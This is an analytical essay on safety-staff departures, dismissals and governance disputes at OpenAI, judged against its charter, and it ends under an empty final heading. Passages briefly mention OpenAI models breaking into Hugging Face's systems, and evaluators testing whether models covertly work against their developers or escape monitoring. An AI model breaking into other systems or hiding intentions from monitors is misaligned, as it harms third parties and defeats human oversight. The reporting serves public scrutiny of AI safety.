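The departures of 2024 followed a failed attempt to remove Altman. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned five days later after employees protested. Sutskever, who was a director and chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal. He later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. One of his memos puts "Lying" first in an opening list of what he saw as Altman's patterns of behaviour.

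Other senior people gave similar testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until the crisis, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but only if its leaders kept the board informed.

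Candour toward directors isn't one of the charter's principles, but it matters because the directors were the people who could hold OpenAI to its duty to humanity, and they could not do that if the chief executive misled them. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers used testimony from the same two women to argue that the company's leaders had believed massive outside investment was necessary. The jury sided with OpenAI.

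In response to complaints about his changing commitments, Altman told The New Yorker that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, in a field that changes extremely quickly. That is a fair defence of revising a policy, but it doesn't address the charge that he misled his board.

### The departures of 2024

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined in 2022, quit in April 2024. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". His doubts began before the boardroom crisis, but he told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

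He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If OpenAI was holding back this research because the findings were embarrassing, and not for safety or security, that would be a clear move away from the charter's principle of cooperation. After leaving, Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, publicly accused OpenAI of opposing a California AI safety bill in bad faith.

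In May, Sutskever and Jan Leike left within days of each other. They had co-led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for finding ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever, who went on to found his own AI company, criticised nobody. He expressed confidence that OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", and the only reason he gave for leaving was a new project that mattered to him personally. His farewell is hard to reconcile with his memos. He may have changed his mind about Altman, thought the company would do well regardless, or just been polite.

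Leike was much blunter. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend far more effort preparing for its next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. His statement is the critics' best testimony, because he ran the work he was describing and the charter's commitment to long-term safety covers it directly.

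But John Schulman, a co-founder who had been due to take over Leike's role, contradicted him three months later, when he left for Anthropic in August. Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He volunteered that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to NBC DFW. Critics who count him among those who lost faith in OpenAI are ignoring that statement. He then left Anthropic too, and by February 2025 he was moving to a startup that Murati had founded, Fortune (2025) reported.

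Miles Brundage's departure is mixed evidence for this view. He had worked at OpenAI for over six years, most recently as senior adviser on its readiness for AGI, telling executives and the board what was missing. He left in October to do policy research in the nonprofit sector. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more independence and that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped to write OpenAI's. Still, his account gives some support to Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing, and he was friendlier to OpenAI than Kokotajlo was.

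Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Critics often quote this against OpenAI, but he said he didn't think the company's leaders would dispute it, and that being unready now is different from being off course. He called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction and still advised most people to take a job at OpenAI if they could get one. A critic may reply that someone with Brundage's access would not leave if the executives were taking his advice. That may be true, but it is a guess and not one of the reasons he gave.

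OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, when he left. Rosie Campbell, a team member, could not find another place in the company to do the work she wanted to do, and left at the end of the year. In her farewell message, she reminded colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI. In 2026, she testified for Musk that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, and that the mission would be hard to achieve without work like her team's.

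Many others left in 2024 without giving a public reason. Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, at first answered "no comment" when people asked why. Goldman lists eight more researchers who had left by August, including Schulman. Kokotajlo suspected that most shared his concerns but could not speak for all of them.

### Advertising and the Pentagon contract

The two best-known resignations of early 2026 were about what OpenAI sold and to whom. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years working on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in February, when the company began showing ads in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she accepted that AI models are expensive to run and did not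 think advertising was bad in itself.

Users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and she worried that a company selling advertising against those confidences would be tempted to manipulate those users. She did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" about two years earlier.

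The charter's principle of broadly distributed benefits gives reasons both for and against advertising. Advertising can pay for access for people who could not afford a subscription, which spreads the benefits of AI more widely. But it also gives OpenAI a financial interest that can conflict with its users' interests, and the charter promises to minimise such conflicts. Hitzig argued that a company could design a way to avoid both excluding people and manipulating them. Her resignation suggests that she thought OpenAI wasn't trying hard enough to do this, but introducing advertisements did not in itself break the charter.

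Caitlin Kalinowski resigned in March over OpenAI's contract to supply its models to the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's talks with the department had collapsed after Anthropic insisted on strict limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that she also said her decision was "about principle, not people" and that she respected Altman.

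OpenAI promised in its charter not to enable undue concentration of power, and a government using AI to watch its citizens without a judge's approval would be a good example of that. OpenAI replied that the contract ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the company had accepted looser language allowing "all lawful use", which leaves room for interpretation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Whether the contract breaches the charter therefore depends on how the department uses the models and who interprets the terms.

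Kalinowski's complaint was narrower. She objected to the haste, and Altman partly agreed, admitting that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* reports. OpenAI also pointed out that she ran hardware and operations within the robotics division and was neither a researcher nor the head of robotics. That weakens any claim that she knew the contract in detail, though she could still judge how much senior staff had discussed it.

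More staff left that summer, and OpenAI dismissed employees in October. The dismissals are a different kind of evidence because the company made the choice. The table lists the people discussed so far whose reasons for leaving are on record.

| Who left | Role | Tone on leaving | Next step | Part of the charter at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, December 2020 | Vice president of research | Friendly; critical later | Co-founded Anthropic | Long-term safety; stop-and-assist clause |
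| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Critical | Public advocacy on AI safety | Long-term safety; cooperative orientation |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | Chief scientist; co-led Superalignment | Friendly | Founded an AI company | Long-term safety |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Head of alignment; co-led Superalignment | Critical | Anthropic | Long-term safety |
| John Schulman, August 2024 | Co-founder and researcher | Friendly; praised support for alignment | Anthropic, then Murati's startup | None, by his own account |
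| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Friendly, with reservations | Nonprofit policy work | Long-term safety; cooperative orientation |
| Rosie Campbell, late 2024 | Policy researcher, AGI Readiness | Regretful | A break before choosing | Long-term safety; broadly distributed benefits |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher on safety policy and pricing | Critical | None reported at the time | Broadly distributed benefits |
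| Caitlin Kalinowski, March 2026 | Hardware and robotics operations | Critical of the decision, warm about colleagues | None reported at the time | Broadly distributed benefits |

Four of the nine openly criticised OpenAI as they left, and Campbell did so more gently. It is fair to say "many" did, but "most" would overstate it. The four had different complaints, and Hitzig's and Kalinowski's were not about neglect of AGI safety.

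### The promise of 20 percent

The best support for Leike's account is a promise OpenAI made when it launched his team, Superalignment, in July 2023. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and AI researchers can do little without it.

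The team never received anything close to that, according to six people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Its regular quarterly allocation was far smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Five of the sources said access got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, which had left the team without Sutskever's influence. Another said the problems had been there from the start.

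The New Yorker later reported that Superalignment had received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, less than promised, and on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI could argue that it never broke the promise as written, because the wording is loose. The promise covers only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have been a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also didn't set a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure is too low for the first two readings but fits the third.

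The third reading isn't a convincing defence, though. Nobody who heard the announcement would have expected OpenAI to postpone most of the work on an urgent problem until 2026, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before the fourth year. Even if the wording was loose enough to excuse the shortfall, the managers who refused the team's requests knew what the company had told the public.

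The charter leaves OpenAI to decide how much safety research is required. In July 2023 OpenAI published the amount it had decided on, but then provided a small fraction of it. Outsiders can therefore judge OpenAI's safety research by the company's own standard, instead of relying, as they usually must, on their own opinion of how much is enough.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for rigorous testing of models under development, with a "very tight feedback loop", and put less emphasis on theoretical work about future systems. They may have been right that this would make AI safer. That would be a good reason to announce a new plan for the computing power, but it doesn't explain why the team had to fight for chips while OpenAI's promise of computing power was still in place.

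### Three closed teams

OpenAI has closed three teams whose work was close to the charter's aims. It disbanded the first, Superalignment, in May 2024 and moved the team's roughly 25 members elsewhere in the company. In October it closed AGI Readiness. Campbell testified that this team worried especially about a few companies gaining control of a disproportionate share of AI capability, a danger the charter describes as an undue concentration of power. The team's economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams.

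Brundage arranged for some of AGI Readiness's projects to go to a newer team, Mission Alignment, which Altman had announced in September 2024. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission. By early 2026 OpenAI had disbanded that team as well and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

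The handover makes the pattern look worse. OpenAI closed one team, passed some of its projects to a second, and then closed the second within about a year and a half. That is harder to explain as routine reorganization than a single closure would be. Projects that move twice in that time are likely to lose people and momentum, even if no one intends to end them.

However, the work may have continued elsewhere in the company, which the charter allows. OpenAI said it had moved Superalignment's researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Even Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the remaining researchers had joined teams where they could continue similar projects.

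Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 remained. By his estimate, the company had lost nearly half of them within months. He added that nobody had coordinated the departures: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

This is one former employee's rough count, made four months after he left, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. It does not cover hiring since then. OpenAI did not offer its own count, but a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". That does not answer Kokotajlo, because the charter's safety principle is about AGI, and preparing for AGI is different from making today's products safe.

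Goldman also quotes an objection from the other direction. Several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the danger from AGI was overblown and AGI itself decades away. If they were right, losing these specialists would matter less to the world. But OpenAI could not use their view to excuse neglecting the danger, because it wrote its charter on the assumption that the danger is serious.

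In 2026, reporters from The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or permanent loss of control. A representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the reporters that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's reply proves little about what researchers are doing, but Altman's answer matters more because he decides what the company funds. His answer is also much vaguer than the charter's promise.

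### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned. For some employees this was worth millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

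Kokotajlo refused to sign, although by his own account the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much money to be free to air a personal grievance, so his refusal shows that he was sincere, though not that he was right about OpenAI. He is the only person in the table known to have made such a choice, so the claim that departing staff risked money to speak rests mainly on his case. Most of Kahn's sources on the computing promise insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their equity.

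After Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which he said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision but should have. The company began to rewrite its exit paperwork, and Altman invited former employees who were worried about what they had signed to contact him.

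Days later, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave the holding company managing employees' equity sweeping power over that equity. Other senior executives had signed documents with similar threats, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The policy affected everyone who left. Even if Altman signed the papers without reading every clause and didn't know about the policy, several of the people who reported to him did.

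OpenAI's exit agreements also went against its promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees. They gave the people best placed to warn the public about a safety problem a large financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI deserves credit for backing down, but it did so only after a journalist found out about the agreements.

The agreements also make friendly farewells from before May 2024 harder to interpret. Someone who left in 2022 and said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet for financial reasons. Sutskever's warm message came just before the terms became public, though nobody has shown that they influenced it. Schulman and Brundage left after OpenAI had backed away from the terms, so their kind words deserve more weight.

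### When a disagreement is a breach

People who specialise in a risk tend to think that their employer spends too little on it, and Leike would probably have wanted more computing power for alignment at any company. Even if his complaint that OpenAI had the wrong "core priorities" was correct, it could describe a disagreement over strategy rather than a departure from the charter, because OpenAI also promised in the charter to stay at the cutting edge, which takes money and products.

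Under cross-examination, Campbell testified that massive computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may be right, since OpenAI could in principle serve its mission without building AGI itself. But OpenAI wrote in the charter that it expected to need substantial resources and that policy and safety work alone would not be enough. By that standard, her view differed from the charter, and OpenAI was following the charter when it bought more chips.

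Motives don't settle the question either. Amodei, Leike and Schulman all went to a competitor, and Amodei's stake in it gives him an interest in OpenAI having a bad reputation. The people who stayed have interests too. Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, acknowledged that his equity in the company was worth more than $10 million. OpenAI also isn't the only laboratory that loses safety staff. Around the time Hitzig resigned, the head of Anthropic's safeguards work also left with a public warning, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* notes.

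A better test of whether a disputed decision is a matter of strategy or a breach is whether the charter leaves it to OpenAI's judgement. The charter does so for advertising, the balance between theory and testing, and the layout of teams. It leaves much less room for OpenAI to withhold research on risk to protect its image, or to give an investor a veto over the terms on which it would help a rival. The public evidence for the first is Kokotajlo's word, with some support from Brundage, and the evidence for the second is Amodei's notes. The computing promise is better documented than either, since OpenAI published it and several people who knew the team's work agree on how little computing power the team received.

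## The dismissals and the resignation of October 2026

Far less is on record about the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October. Critics think OpenAI punished them for working closely with outside safety groups, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on confidential information. The same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. His resignation has no known link to the dismissals.

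### What the three researchers worked on

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter published on 8 October. They addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

Korbak and Balesni both helped investigate the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent assessment, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. They also studied monitorability, or how well people can spot a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

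All three knew the outside evaluators well. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, one of those evaluators, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. That background made them good at working with such groups, and it may also have made them more willing than their managers to trust outsiders.

### What OpenAI alleges and how they answer

OpenAI's statements have been brief and general. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). It later alleged a pattern of misconduct that included several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). After the letter appeared, OpenAI replied that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of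 "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said what the information was, who received it or which policies the three broke.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. He says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three add in the letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

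OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. But a week before Korbak spoke, the Journal reported that the case involved confidential information and an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. This fits what Korbak says OpenAI told him. The report doesn't show whether he shared something he shouldn't have, which is possible even for someone whose job is to talk to an auditor, because some information is still off limits.

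Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep their models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. So the researchers accept that he gave documents to outsiders, and the dispute is presumably about what the documents contained or who had approved sharing them. The directors and executives could confirm or deny his account, but the letter doesn't name them or give the reason OpenAI gave him for his dismissal. ABC News reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

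Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, unmarked among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

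Her case should be the easiest to check, since OpenAI would have the IT request and her message to the executive. If her account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to an accident she reported herself. Calling one accident a pattern would also be odd, though OpenAI used that phrase about the three together.

In the letter, the three also respond to two rumours. The first is that they were the source for an article The Information published on 1 September, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitoring it. They say that they were not, don't know who was, and had no motive, because the article undermined their own work. The second is about a shared board-level memo. They say that nobody at OpenAI raised this rumour with them and that it rests on "a mistaken assumption", but they don't say whether any of them ever shared such a memo.

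OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, whereas the researchers say that conduct OpenAI considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Both could be partly right. A general confidentiality rule may have been clear even though nobody had worked out how it applied to an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could resolve much of this by publishing the policy, which need not reveal any secrets. The researchers have given a far more detailed account, but they chose the details, and almost all of it rests on their word.

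### Whether it was retaliation

All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before. On 10 September Balesni wrote that he saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans. Korbak posted the next day that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned about rushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own capabilities. Tech Times UK found no reporting that tied these comments to the dismissals.

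The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to get rid of staff who were worried about the speed of AI development, though it looks bad. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on the subject, so if that had been the company's aim, it could have dismissed many others. Altman had also backed Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

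It is more plausible that OpenAI became stricter about contact with outsiders, which is the letter's main complaint. Wang put it more strongly in a social media post, writing that the message to colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The dismissals could discourage colleagues from doing either even if OpenAI had good reason for all three, because employees who can't tell what is allowed will avoid anything that might not be.

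In the charter, OpenAI promises to cooperate with outside institutions, but it allows for secrecy on safety and security grounds, so the charter would not protect an employee who passed real secrets to an evaluator. But if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the ordinary contact that an independent investigation needs, it moved away from that promise. Balesni's case relates to the same principle and to OpenAI's concern in the charter about a race, because a company has less reason to keep its models monitorable if its rivals don't. On the known facts, Wang's case is about an inbox and doesn't relate to the charter.

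### The letter's recommendations

Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing auditors' access.
2. OpenAI should preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models. As long as safety depends on monitoring, neither it nor its rivals should go ahead with developments that make monitoring harder.
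3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

OpenAI's leaders have already endorsed part of the second. Jakub Pachocki has said publicly that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The third would burden OpenAI very little, and it would help whichever side is right about the dismissals, because a written rule protects both secrets and staff.

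By early December there was no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee had replied, though it may have looked into the matter privately. The committee can halt a model's release, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its authority over safety extends to the dismissal of safety staff.

### Altman's promise to outside evaluators

More is known about what happened to the first recommendation. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the field and that Anthropic had already announced a similar programme.

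OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR was among them, although the researchers had feared that OpenAI would drop it. The table gives the main terms, drawn from the organisations' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
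| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further study of monitoring is preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |

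Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also say publicly what it was unable to assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions Transluce's staff will work under.

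But the assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back.

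OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says the pilots fulfill a voluntary safety pledge that AI companies made to the White House in late September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the pilots, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

Ordinary employees don't work from a list of approved colleagues, though "employee-like" is a vague standard and a large company doesn't show every employee everything. If someone who isn't on Apollo's list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

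These rules are at least clearer than the ones Korbak described, and they protect confidential information. But they will discourage the employees an auditor most needs to hear from, because someone worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to speak up if the company has to know first. Two months after announcing the promise, OpenAI had moved toward the charter's principle of cooperation by letting in four outside groups, but it had not given them what Altman had said they would get.

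### Robinson's resignation

Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. His essay appeared on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals. TechCrunch covered his resignation but reported no connection between it and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

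Robinson's argument is about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing its systems in stages, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He calls this trial and error and accepts that OpenAI has thrived on it. But he writes that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", such as the Hugging Face incident, and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable.

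He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". With several independent safeguards, one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He writes that AI companies don't know how to work like this, "but other people do". He doesn't blame his former colleagues, whom he calls smart and hard-working, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). He thinks a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" can't take enough care.

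The comparison has limits. Engineers understand reactor failures much better than anyone understands the failures of advanced AI models, and AI developers learn partly by watching people use their systems. The nuclear industry also learned some of its caution from accidents. But Robinson's main point still holds, because poor understanding is a reason for more layers of protection.

Unlike the dismissals, Robinson's resignation concerns the charter's principle of long-term safety, because he says OpenAI is now moving too fast to take adequate precautions. He wrote safety reports for successive launches, so he is well placed to judge the pace. His view that the precautions are inadequate is an informed opinion, which readers can assess without trusting his account of private events.

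In response, OpenAI said that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that week because the model had failed OpenAI's safety tests. This is good evidence that the company will hold back a product that fails its tests, but it only partly answers Robinson, because the failure he cites happened during testing, before any launch.

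## The view that the departures show turnover or reorganisation

Unlike Robinson, many of the senior people who left OpenAI in 2026 had no public quarrel with the company. By 21 August, Business Insider had counted thirteen senior departures that year, and TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* added a fourteenth. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told The Wall Street Journal that because of the attention on the company, "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise".

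People who think the departures are weak evidence against OpenAI make three separate claims. The first is that staff leave every fast-growing company, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the departures. The second is that OpenAI moved its safety work rather than cutting it. The third and most ambitious is that the company dropped side projects to concentrate on AGI, so some departures accompany a return to its mission. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could lose executives for ordinary reasons while its safety teams also lost influence.

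### Executives who left for ordinary reasons

The table lists the departures between April and August 2026 that matter most to these claims.

| Who left | Role | Reason on record | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Weil, April | Vice president, OpenAI for Science | OpenAI was breaking up the unit | Other groups took it over |
| Bill Peebles, April | Head of Sora, a video app | OpenAI was closing the app | It ended |
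| Fidji Simo, July | Chief executive of applications | Chronic illness | Three executives divided it |
| Joshua Achiam, July | Chief futurist | To pursue the mission elsewhere | Not known |
| Johannes Heidecke, July | Head of safety systems | A merger of safety and research | An interim successor took over |
| Chloé Bakalar, July | Head of ethics | None | Nobody replaced her |
| Brad Lightcap, August | Special projects; previously chief operating officer | A new venture | Not known |
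| Denise Dresser, August | Chief revenue officer | "Other opportunities" | An outside hire took over |

Simo was effectively OpenAI's second-in-command, and two-thirds of the organisation reported to her. She went on medical leave in April with a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate and blood flow. In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she said she had postponed medical tests and new therapies to stay focused on the job. Stanciuc reports in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (2026) that her recovery took longer than she had hoped and that she became a part-time adviser in July. Hinchliffe reports in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026) that Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, also left her role because of her health. Neither case is evidence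 about the charter, and counting them as departures makes the total look more alarming than it is.

Lightcap had been at OpenAI since 2018 and built its first finance, legal and personnel teams. He said he was leaving to work on "a few important new things the world will need to get right" as AI advances, and added, "I believe in OpenAI more than ever", according to Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. His explanation is believable, even though departing executives can easily say friendly things and he may still own shares in a company that is preparing to list. Two former employees told Forlini that many people at OpenAI had made around $10 million each when the company bought back shares, and people with that much money can leave a demanding job without having a grievance.

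Dresser lasted less than a year. Her successor is Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, one unnamed source described the summer's departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Another said Brockman wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. If they are right, OpenAI chose some of these departures, and the executives' opinions of the charter had little to do with them. The changes would then be better evidence that OpenAI wants more business customers than of the executives' views.

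Other cases look like ordinary movement between technology companies. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in late 2024 for Mira Murati's startup, returned in early 2026 and left again five months later. Chris Malone, the head of data centres, left in August after OpenAI had divided his job among three people. Neither he nor the company gave a reason.

Turnover therefore explains the departures of most of the business executives, but it is a less convincing explanation for those of the people who led safety work. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. The comparison is slightly unfair, because it lumps together several different jobs and Heidecke held his for two years. Still, ordinary turnover would not explain why OpenAI kept closing or rearranging the safety teams, as it had already done three times before the summer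 of 2026.

### The merger of safety and research

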